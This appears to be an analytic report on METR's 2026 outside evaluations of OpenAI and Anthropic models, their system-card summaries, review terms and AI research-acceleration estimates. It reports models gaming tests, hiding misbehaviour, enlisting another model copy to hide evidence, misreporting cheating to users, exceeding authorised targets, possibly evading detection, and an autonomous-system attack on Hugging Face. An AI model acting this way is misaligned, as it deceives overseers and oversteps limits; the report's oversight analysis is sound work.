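Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour, and the incidents OpenAI reported included attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence. METR found it reassuring that these faults were so visible. OpenAI had monitored its internal use of the model and reported what it found. It had also avoided training the model on its chain of thought, a practice that might have taught it to hide its intentions. METR reasoned that if OpenAI could catch these faults, it would probably also catch worse ones, such as systematic attempts to gain power.

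By the same reasoning, a later model with fewer visible faults could be more worrying, because training might have taught it to evade detection. OpenAI has since reported that in a new test with difficult or impossible tasks, Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time without production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. That may be a real improvement, but a single test of visible behaviour can't rule out that Astra had recognised the test or become better at hiding. METR wrote that a traditional pre-release evaluation can't settle this, because doing so would take deep access to the developer's internal systems. OpenAI agreed to admit embedded assessors in November.

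### OpenAI's summary in the system card

METR published its report on 26 June 2026, the day OpenAI opened Sol to a small group of partners. OpenAI also released its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) that day, in which it promised an updated version for the general release. That version, dated 9 July, has one paragraph on METR's evaluation. OpenAI labels the paragraph as its own summary and links to the full report.

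| | METR's report | OpenAI's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Unusually high rate of cheating | Yes | Yes |
| Time horizon not a robust measurement | Yes | Yes |
| The three estimates and their intervals | Yes | No |
| Examples of the cheating | Two | None |
| Possible reasons for the cheating | The model's tendencies, the prompts and the task wording | Better instruction following and greater persistence |
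| Grounds for the conclusion about AI research | OpenAI's benchmark scores and the long-term trend | Evaluation results and incident reports from OpenAI |
| Warning about later models with fewer visible faults | Yes | No |
| Non-disclosure agreement and OpenAI's approval | Yes | No |

The summary is accurate on the most important point, that METR didn't trust the measurement. Leaving out the three figures may have kept journalists from quoting 270 hours as an achievement, but it also keeps readers of the card from learning that the standard scoring rule put Sol at 11.3 hours, and that the choice of rule changed the result by a factor of more than 20.

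OpenAI suggests that Sol sometimes breaks a test's rules because it is persistent in pursuing the task. This could explain why it looks for exploits, but not why it hides them. In the same card, OpenAI reports that the UK AI Security Institute gave Sol machine-learning tasks with instructions to aim for impossibly good scores. In its private reasoning, Sol often called its strategies cheating, but it then played them down or left them out when it reported to the user. At least in that test, it hadn't simply misunderstood the rules.

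### The terms of the evaluation

METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post before publication. According to a footnote by METR, both sides informally understood that OpenAI would check for confidential information, not approve METR's conclusions, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone in response to the review. METR was also free to publish anything that relied only on public information.

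However, OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on confidential information. METR therefore warned that its work "shouldn't be interpreted as robust formal oversight or accountability". It still supported the arrangement as a way to try third-party evaluation without the friction of a formal oversight role.

The published text gives some reason to believe METR's account of the review. OpenAI approved a report saying that its model had cheated more than any other public model METR had tested in that harness. The report also said that the model hid misbehaviour and couldn't be measured reliably. A company that used its review to protect its image would probably have objected. But the overall conclusion was favourable to OpenAI, and readers don't know what would have happened if METR had judged the model too dangerous to release.

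### Earlier work with OpenAI

METR's work with OpenAI goes back to GPT-4, when METR was still part of the Alignment Research Center and called ARC Evals. Before the model's release in March 2023, METR's staff tested whether early versions could copy themselves to other computers and acquire resources without human help. The models did poorly, but the testers couldn't train them further to bring out hidden abilities and never had access to the final version.

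By April 2025, METR was testing o3 on long software tasks before the model's release. It found that o3 tried to exploit the tests in 1% to 2% of all runs, an early case of the problem that later made its measurement of Sol unreliable.

For GPT-5, in August 2025, METR also obtained written assurances from OpenAI about things it couldn't test from outside, including how the company had trained the model. These allowed METR to draw a broader conclusion, which holds only if the assurances were true. They also gave OpenAI a reason to check the report's text. METR noted that OpenAI had to approve the GPT-5 report, and that no other report on METR's website had needed such approval.

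The exception became the usual arrangement for OpenAI's models. METR accepted the same terms for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which had a time horizon of 162 minutes, with an interval of 75 to 350 minutes. METR had already concluded that small improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to be dangerous, so it could ask whether the new model was a small improvement, and its own measurement suggested that it was. With Sol, METR again relied on the trend but had no usable measurement to compare with it.

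METR now argues that periodic company-wide assessments are a better way to judge the risk of misconduct by models than testing one model at its release. It made such an assessment for its first *Frontier Risk Report*, examining the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with confidential information about how the models were used.

### Too few long tasks

Sol would have been hard to measure even if it had never cheated. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 take a person 16 hours or more, and METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. Sol's standard estimate is below that limit, but the interval around it extends to 40 hours.

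When METR (2026) introduced the suite in January, it already acknowledged that relatively few of the tasks were still difficult for the newest models. In March, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* how this affected the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which was about 12 hours with an interval of 5.3 to 66. When a model solves nearly every task, the point where the curve drops to 50% depends on its few failures. Cotra also noted that the human times for long tasks are more often guesses.

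Training can also inflate a model's horizon. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of an earlier version of the chart, counted only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most for the leading models at the time. Many were hacking contests and machine-learning exercises, which developers train their models on anyway. Completing one or two more of these tasks would have lengthened a model's horizon considerably, even if the model hadn't improved as much at other work.

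The human times are another source of error. When *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included the uncertainty in those times, the confidence intervals became 14% wider. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, which would put Sol's 11.3 hours anywhere from 5 to 26 hours. The doubling time hardly changed in any of these variations, because an error that affects all models alike doesn't change the trend. The trend is therefore more reliable than any one model's figure, but it could still be distorted if METR used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test.

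METR's formula also simplifies the shape of the curve by assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for a model by the same amount. Fithian (2026) dropped this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and fitted a flexible curve to the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks. Tasks that take humans 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the systems, while difficulty rose fairly steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

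### METR's November 2026 update

METR responded by adding harder tasks. It published the results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Some of the new tasks would take people far longer than those in the old suite. Others are open-ended and require judgement, such as designing a test for AI models.

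*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. But most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, and as tasks get longer, the horizon depends more on METR's estimates of how long people take. Timing three experts on a 40-hour task would take 120 hours of skilled work, and reducing the uncertainty would require many more tasks of this length.

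The models did much worse on tasks where no program could check the answer. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when METR asked them to design evaluations for its own use, its staff considered none of the results useful. The models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal reports some improvement on the design task, where METR's staff rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier every model had been clearly below it.

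There are only a few of these tasks and people have to judge the answers, so it is hard to fit a curve or estimate how quickly models are improving. Matt Putz of METR told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". A suite of only tasks that software can mark would be easier to score but would leave out skills that AI research depends on, such as choosing which question to pursue.

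Internal company data suggest that this omission is large. OpenAI acknowledged in November that its models do worse on the work its employees give them than on the tasks in METR's original suite. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the author and investor Naam (2026) compared horizons on real work, based on company data, with estimates in line with METR's chart, both at an 80% success rate. The horizons on real work were about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google. The estimates in line with METR's chart were roughly 9 and 6 hours, or 33 and 41 times as long. The exact ratios are uncertain because METR had not measured the longer horizons directly, so Naam inferred them from the models' scores on Epoch AI's general index.

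## METR and Claude Mythos 5.1: an outside review based mostly on the developer's evidence

METR ran its own tests on GPT-5.6 Sol but couldn't get a usable measurement. About two months later, it assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 using mostly evidence from Anthropic. In the summary of the September 2026 system card, Anthropic judged that the model posed a low risk of automating or greatly speeding up AI research, and said in one sentence that METR's testing had produced "findings consistent with this assessment". METR's own text, in section 2.3.6 of the card, is more hedged and includes no check of the card's benchmark scores.

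### From testing Mythos 5 to reviewing Mythos 5.1

In June 2026, METR (2026) ran the previous model, Mythos 5, on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, hoping to find the upper limit of the model's abilities quickly. Mythos 5 generally did better than an early snapshot of Claude Mythos Preview, and it solved some tasks that no public model METR had evaluated could solve. It still occasionally misread subtle instructions, and on a separate, open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information mattered most.

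METR didn't find the limit of Mythos 5's abilities because the model failed too few of the tasks, and METR wrote that it would need to build more hard ones. The results looked like an ordinary improvement over earlier models, and a small amount of extra evidence from Anthropic supported that reading. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but said that a more confident assessment would take more time, more evaluations and more information from Anthropic.

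Anthropic gave METR much more information for Mythos 5.1. METR received scores on 212 benchmarks for the new model and other Anthropic models, along with answers to a questionnaire about the model's abilities and factors relevant to controlling it. It also interviewed a member of Anthropic's AI R&D Intel team. METR named this material as a primary basis for its assessment, together with what it already knew about trends and earlier models. METR supplemented this with three tests of its own during 10 business days of access, when it could see the model's reasoning.

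The card's capability chapter reports just over thirty benchmarks, so METR saw many scores that readers can't. But METR took these scores from Anthropic and doesn't describe rerunning any of the benchmarks. Its own three tests don't appear in the card's score tables. METR's assessment therefore gives readers no evidence about whether Fable 5.1 completed 55.8% of Terminal-Bench 4.0.

### What METR's three tests showed

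Budget NanoGPT Speedrun is a constrained version of a public competition to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. Mythos 5.1 did much better on it than Fable 5 and Opus 5, but METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had optimised the models' training for tasks like this one.

This differs from contamination because the model need not have seen any answers. A speedrun has a clear measure of success, so a developer can create many similar exercises and reward the model for each improvement. The resulting skill is real, and it is useful to Anthropic if its own research includes such problems. But such training makes the speedrun a poorer guide to how well the model does other kinds of research.

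In Sunlight, an agent does open-ended research and writes a report. Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA) tests conceptual reasoning with a dataset of rated arguments. Mythos 5.1 performed below expert level on both. METR thought these tests required the most judgement, and the Anthropic researcher it interviewed had reported a similar weakness.

METR's text in the card contains no scores, error margins or numbers of attempts for any of the three tests, so readers can't tell how much better a "markedly better" result was, or whether chance could explain it.

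METR inferred that Mythos 5.1, like other leading models, is especially strong when a task has a clear measure of success and plenty of feedback. METR tentatively believes that much AI research is different because feedback is rarer and more expensive, so researchers need foresight and what they call "taste". Mythos 5.1 was still below experts in these skills, so METR concluded, as it had for Mythos 5, that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks.

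The weakest point in this argument is its description of AI research, which METR doesn't support with any measurement. If a company could turn much of its research into short experiments with clear scores, a model with these strengths could speed up the work a lot without having a senior researcher's judgement. METR partly allowed for this, since it expected Mythos 5.1 to accelerate researchers noticeably and automate limited parts of their work.

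METR didn't estimate how large the acceleration would be. It cited an April survey in which Anthropic's technical staff put their productivity with Mythos Preview at about four times what it would be without AI. Anthropic estimated that overall progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. Productivity and progress can differ this much because researchers also have to wait for experiments and computing power. METR suspected that the staff's figures were too high, though it didn't assess Anthropic's method. In METR's own survey of 349 technical workers, published in May, the median self-reported gain in the value of their work was 1.4 to 2 times, and METR had doubts about that lower figure too.

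### The card's summary and METR's conclusions

| Anthropic's summary | METR's text |
|---|---|
| The risk from automated AI research is low. | METR gives no rating of the risk. |
| The model is well below Anthropic's researchers and engineers. | The model is below expert level in research judgement, but especially strong on tasks with clear measures of success. |
| The model's ability to speed up research is in line with current trends. | The speedrun result is consistent with an above-trend increase in specific research abilities. METR gives no estimate of the speed-up. |

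The last row shows that "consistent with" is a weak claim. METR used it for an above-trend increase in some abilities, and Anthropic used it for a speed-up in line with the trend. Both can be right, because a model may improve unusually fast at one part of research without changing the overall pace of research. But someone who reads only the summary won't learn that METR saw a possible above-trend increase.

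In a footnote, METR added that its work "was not meant to verify claims about compliance" with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated research by meeting either of two conditions. The first is that models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is that AI progress accelerates dramatically and automation is probably the cause.

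Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 met neither condition. It based this on its staff's daily experience with the model and its own measures of progress, and its concluding section doesn't cite METR. But in the summary, the sentence about METR comes directly after Anthropic's verdict, so it is easy to read as outside confirmation, although a footnote on page 40 rules out that reading.

The summary also leaves out some of Anthropic's own doubts. Later in the card, Anthropic acknowledged it was less confident than in earlier risk reports. Models had outgrown its most concrete tests, and it was seeing early signs of possible acceleration. It also warned that its indicators lag, so they might not show a very recent acceleration.

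### How much support the findings give

A finding is consistent with a claim if both can be true, but it supports the claim only if it would have been less likely had the claim been false.

If Mythos 5.1 could replace Anthropic's senior researchers, METR would probably have seen expert-level work on Sunlight. It saw weaker work, which is evidence that the model can't replace them. But METR might also have found an excellent speedrun and weak judgement, as it did, if the model couldn't replace anyone but was doubling the pace of research by running quick experiments very well.

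Invented numbers can illustrate the difference. If METR's results had a 90% chance of occurring when the model can't replace researchers and a 10% chance when it can, the results would multiply the odds against replacement by nine. If they had a 90% chance when research isn't accelerating dramatically and a 60% chance when it is, the results would multiply the odds against dramatic acceleration by only 1.5. METR's findings support Anthropic much more on the first condition of its threshold than on the second.

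### When two assessments share evidence

Anthropic judged the trend partly with its own index of overall ability, which combined 46 benchmarks for Mythos 5.1. METR had Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks. Both organisations also relied on the impressions of Anthropic's researchers. If a faulty setup had lowered the model's scores, or if the researchers had underestimated the model, both assessments would have been too low.

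Suppose a model has a dangerous ability, and that Anthropic and METR would each overlook it 10% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, both overlook it only 1% of the time. But suppose that in 8% of cases, faults in the shared evidence mislead both of them. In the other 92%, each would have to overlook the ability about 2.2% of the time for its total to remain 10%. The chance that both overlook it is then

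$$0.08 + 0.92 \times 0.022^2 \approx 0.08$$

In this example, the second assessment reduces the risk of a mistake from 10% to 8%, rather than to 1%. Nobody knows the real figures for Anthropic and METR, but a second reviewer helps only when it doesn't make the same errors as the first.

METR's review added to Anthropic's even where both used the same data, because a second reader can find mistakes in the reasoning. For example, METR was sceptical about the staff survey. Its three tests also produced new evidence, though they are a small addition to 212 scores.

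METR also used a source it couldn't disclose. This source made METR more confident about the upper limit of the model's abilities, which is the most important thing to know when judging whether a model is dangerous. METR had failed to find an upper limit when it tested Mythos 5. Readers don't know whether the information came from Anthropic, so they can't tell whether it made the assessment more independent.

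An outside evaluator has to rely on some of the developer's evidence. One of Anthropic's internal tests, CoBench, gives a model a past copy of the company's code, logs and internal messages, and asks it to find the cause of a real problem that Anthropic's engineers solved. Anthropic believes that a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%. Mythos 5.1 scored below that, and slightly below Opus 5. CoBench is closer to Anthropic's work than any of METR's three tests, but nobody can run it without the company's private records.

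### The terms of the assessment

Section 2.3.6 of the card doesn't give the terms of METR's work, but METR (2026) does, in a note above the copy of the review on its own website. METR worked under an unpaid agreement and wrote the first draft. Anthropic could then review and edit the text, and METR signed off on the final version. Readers can't see the draft, so they don't know what Anthropic changed. The web page is also easy to miss because METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its reviews and announcements, doesn't include it.

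Anthropic's card nevertheless told readers more about METR's findings than OpenAI's did. OpenAI's card only summarised METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, for which METR had needed OpenAI's approval (METR, 2026). Anthropic printed METR's findings at length, including the hedges, the footnotes and the suspicion about training. Readers who reach page 40 of Anthropic's card can correct the impression that its summary gives.

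In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the newsletter writer SE Gyges (2026) raises a different objection, that METR is too close to Anthropic to judge it. The article quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works in a shared research centre, Constellation, that hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

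These ties could make METR reluctant to criticise Anthropic, even if all its evidence were independent. METR has published some criticism, including the remark about training for the speedrun, but it still needs access to unreleased models, which Anthropic can grant or refuse. Money is probably a smaller concern, since METR takes no payment for these assessments and reported in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months.

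### The Opus 5.5 evaluation

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks after Mythos 5.1. METR (2026) again had 10 business days of access, under the same terms, and ran five tasks, including the speedrun and LMCA. It asked whether using Opus 5.5 would now dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR repeated that it hadn't set out to verify any threshold, and added that it hadn't tried to assess the model's alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developer intends.

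In its summary of the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic wrote that external testing had "produced findings consistent with this determination", this time without naming METR. In the launch post, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), it said only that external evaluators, including METR, had tested the model before release. The next sentence gives the model's record result on Anthropic's own alignment test, so a reader could easily assume that METR had looked at alignment too.

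In June, Anthropic had written that METR's testing of Mythos 5 "was consistent with" the conclusion that the model was well below human engineers and on the expected trend. METR had supported the part about the trend, but it hadn't found the upper limit of the model's abilities. Anthropic used almost the same wording in September, although METR's main evidence had changed from 38 tasks to information from the company, and METR's view of progress had changed from on trend to partly above it. In November, METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers.

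### Reviews of methods and risk reports

METR sometimes reviews a developer's method or argument without testing the model. In October 2025, it published a summary of its review of OpenAI's tests for dangerous abilities in gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download. METR says the summary covers its recommendations for the experiments and OpenAI's follow-up. Advice like this can improve a test's design, but the developer still runs the test and reports the result.

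METR also published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. For the earliest, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR drafts with and without redactions. In a March 2026 review of the Claude Opus 4.6 risk report, METR (2026) listed public and non-public evidence separately. The public evidence included METR's own measurement of the model's time horizon, which METR hadn't made for the review. A list like this helps readers see which evidence the reviewer gathered and which came from the developer.

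The reviews of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August covered two of its sections. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used only the company's internal version of the report, and they called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it made no redactions. METR made minor changes after Anthropic's comments but didn't change its conclusions.

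Anthropic let this review through intact, which is reassuring. But it is hard to judge a veto from published reviews, because the public might never hear about a review that Anthropic blocked.

| METR's work | What METR used | Anthropic's or OpenAI's power over the text | Did METR rerun a published benchmark score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, June 2026 | 38 software tasks, one research task and a little company information | Not stated | No |
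| Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Mostly company information, plus three tests | Review and edit, with METR's sign-off | No |
| Opus 5.5, September 2026 | Five tasks, among other evidence | Review and edit, with METR's sign-off | Not part of its stated purpose |
| gpt-oss, October 2025 | OpenAI's test method | Not stated | Not part of the review as METR describes it |
| Misalignment section of the August risk report, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal report | Veto and redaction, with no redactions made | No |

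METR had far more information for its second review of the August report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), because Anthropic shared the report's private version and extensive other data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

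The disagreement was about acceleration, on which METR's September assessment had offered little evidence. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's public version in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from one of Anthropic's leading indicators that research was going 1.97 times as fast, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

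The review covered the July models, not Mythos 5.1, and a factor of 1.97 is still below two. But one of Anthropic's two reasons for placing Mythos 5.1 below the threshold was that there had been no sustained twofold acceleration. Readers who took "consistent with" in the September card as METR's endorsement of that reason were mistaken, since METR had not estimated the speed-up. They can't settle the question from the later documents either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day as the review.

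## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

METR wrote about the next model, Claude Mythos 5.2, twice, with very different amounts of information. The system card includes a short METR evaluation. METR also covered the model in the November assessment of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, for which it studied internal data for eleven weeks. Anthropic and OpenAI have also agreed to let outside evaluators work in their offices. These evaluators can learn far more than they could by testing a finished model, but they can publish only part of what they see, and little of their work concerns benchmark scores.

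### Two accounts of Mythos 5.2

According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026 together with Fable 5.2, which is again the same model with stronger safeguards. METR's observations in the system card date from 23 September, nearly seven weeks before the release. METR had API access and some information from Anthropic, and relied mainly on the speedrun, a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. METR was uncertain, but thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

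METR refers readers to the later assessment for a broader view. That assessment lists the snapshot METR had tested as "Model 3 Early". The name suggests that later snapshots existed, so METR may not have tested the version that Anthropic released.

Unlike the model test, METR's assessment examined whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, and whether AI was the reason. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October. METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

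Brinsa reports that METR got better access than it had expected, although Anthropic could turn down individual requests. METR did not request or receive access to try the unreleased models, so it took their scores from Anthropic's records.

### How METR estimated the acceleration

METR's main public measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which measures overall ability. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose from March 2024 to October 2025 with how fast they rose afterwards. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

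The internal data affected this result because METR could place unreleased models on the timeline by the date when most Anthropic employees gained access to them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that an earlier Anthropic system card had put the acceleration at about 1.7, and that newer internal models raised the estimate to 1.9. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The unreleased models made a lasting change in pace look more plausible. With only the public models, someone could argue that Anthropic had made one jump with Mythos and then returned to its old pace.

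The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only errors in the models' scores. An index also needs an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, which determines how much progress a given rise in benchmark scores represents. If the index treats the last few tasks on a benchmark as much harder than the rest, recent models will seem to have improved faster. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

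The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look too steep, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

METR also considered other evidence, much of which Anthropic redacted. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. They wouldn't have been surprised if the speedup were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

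*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

The interviews gave evidence on both sides. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but with AI they tried far more. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff's average estimate was that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR treated this as very loose evidence.

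The estimate of 1.9 also depends on the quality of Anthropic's benchmark scores. An error that lowers every model's index score by the same amount doesn't change the rates of improvement. But if newer models benefit more from contamination, or from training on tasks that resemble the benchmarks, the acceleration will look larger than it is.

### The dispute over Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 did not cross its threshold for automated research. A dramatic acceleration of AI progress would cross the threshold if automation probably caused it. Brinsa reports that in August Anthropic had publicly estimated the speed-up at less than twofold.

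In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts Anthropic's decision on a biology threshold and, tentatively, its rating of misalignment risk as low. But he rejects its decision on automated research, which he calls gaslighting, because METR had published its estimate of 1.9, possibly up to 3, only days earlier. He also complains that Anthropic's risk ratings are based on "vibes", since the company collects data and then decides whether the higher numbers cross a threshold. On biology, he asks which number would have been high enough, a question that also applies to research speed.

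Anthropic and Mowshowitz disagree about whether an uncertain estimate of a roughly twofold speedup is enough to cross the threshold. They hardly disagree about the size of the speedup. Anthropic's private estimate in August was just below two. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though he found it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

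Part of the answer depends on how much of the acceleration has to come from AI. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI provides 80% of the extra speed, AI alone accounts for a factor of

$$1 + 0.8 \times 0.9 \approx 1.7$$

This is below two, but AI would still be the main cause of the acceleration, which seems to be all the threshold requires.

The answer also depends on how strong the evidence has to be. METR's interval includes two, so the data neither establish nor rule out a twofold acceleration. Anthropic's decision is defensible if crossing the threshold requires proof. But METR calls it an early warning threshold, and a warning issued only after proof may come too late to be useful, so Mowshowitz has the better argument on this point.

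METR judged only that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz quotes a stronger view from Cotra, who works at METR but describes the study as her colleagues' work. She wrote that, from her reading of the assessment and Anthropic's policy, the company appears to have already crossed the threshold.

### Employee-like access at Anthropic

Anthropic announced a closer arrangement with METR on 15 October 2026, while the acceleration study was still under way. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company has started to give a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the six staff have company equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can't veto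 their reports but can require narrow redactions.

Anthropic's reason for this approach is that it can't publish everything relevant to the safety of its models. Some of the information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can study this information and publish their conclusions, with as much of the evidence as possible. Anthropic wants them to be experts in testing advanced models and to hold no shares in the company. It is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, though its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

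The November assessment is a reason to ask what a redaction clause will cover in practice. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from it. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but not most of the evidence behind them. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers speed up. METR could tell readers which redactions mattered, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

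METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", according to Brinsa. For example, one of METR's most important conclusions was that no obvious bottleneck would stop research from accelerating further over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

An evaluator with access to non-public material can still help readers indirectly by finding mistakes they would miss. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company's summary of a staff survey had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR also criticised the survey's small sample and wording.

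METR concluded that the report didn't adequately support its claim that the models of the time posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR agreed with the claim, but only because of later evidence, including its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6. A developer's conclusion may therefore be right even when the published argument for it is weak.

### OpenAI's narrower terms

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. Two of them, METR and Apollo Research, already tested OpenAI's models. The other two are Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire, a company that studies the models' internal workings.

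| Evaluator | What it examines | What it will publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice | Two reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, and later the company's monitoring | Findings, subject to OpenAI's general rules |
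| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | One report, on released models only |
| Goodfire | The model's internal workings during training | Some findings, though it works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

The evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. The other terms vary. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of unpaid work starting in early December. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff involved, who will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They will also be able to read the models' raw reasoning and many transcripts from earlier training and tests.

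Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, so the public report couldn't mention a serious fault in one of them. Transluce could still raise the fault with the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full findings and can also hear complaints about access and redactions.

Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objected that the scopes were very narrow and that only two of the evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. If employees outside an approved list contact Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. None of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages.

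Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators and stresses that OpenAI invited them voluntarily. But he argues the terms don't meet Altman's promise. OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September, and didn't mention Altman's stronger promise. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work than an outside assessment.

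OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and they can get formal statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, wrote that the company was giving evaluators deep access to the sensitive tools and models that mattered most for the safety claims under review.

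Limited access can be enough to answer a specific question, such as whether a monitoring system catches planted misbehaviour. It is much less useful for finding problems that nobody has thought to ask about. Von Arx said employees "help you find your blind spots". In METR's work at Anthropic, for example, the researcher who named hiring as the biggest cause of the acceleration gave an explanation other than AI, which benchmark scores alone would not have suggested.

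Apollo had also asked for more access than it received. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) argued for access equivalent to an employee's. Its main example was an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on the AI company Hugging Face. Apollo wrote that the problem had arisen much earlier in development, so a test of the final snapshot couldn't have caught it. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to do the embedded work, but the timing supports its case.

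### Apollo's right to state what it couldn't assess

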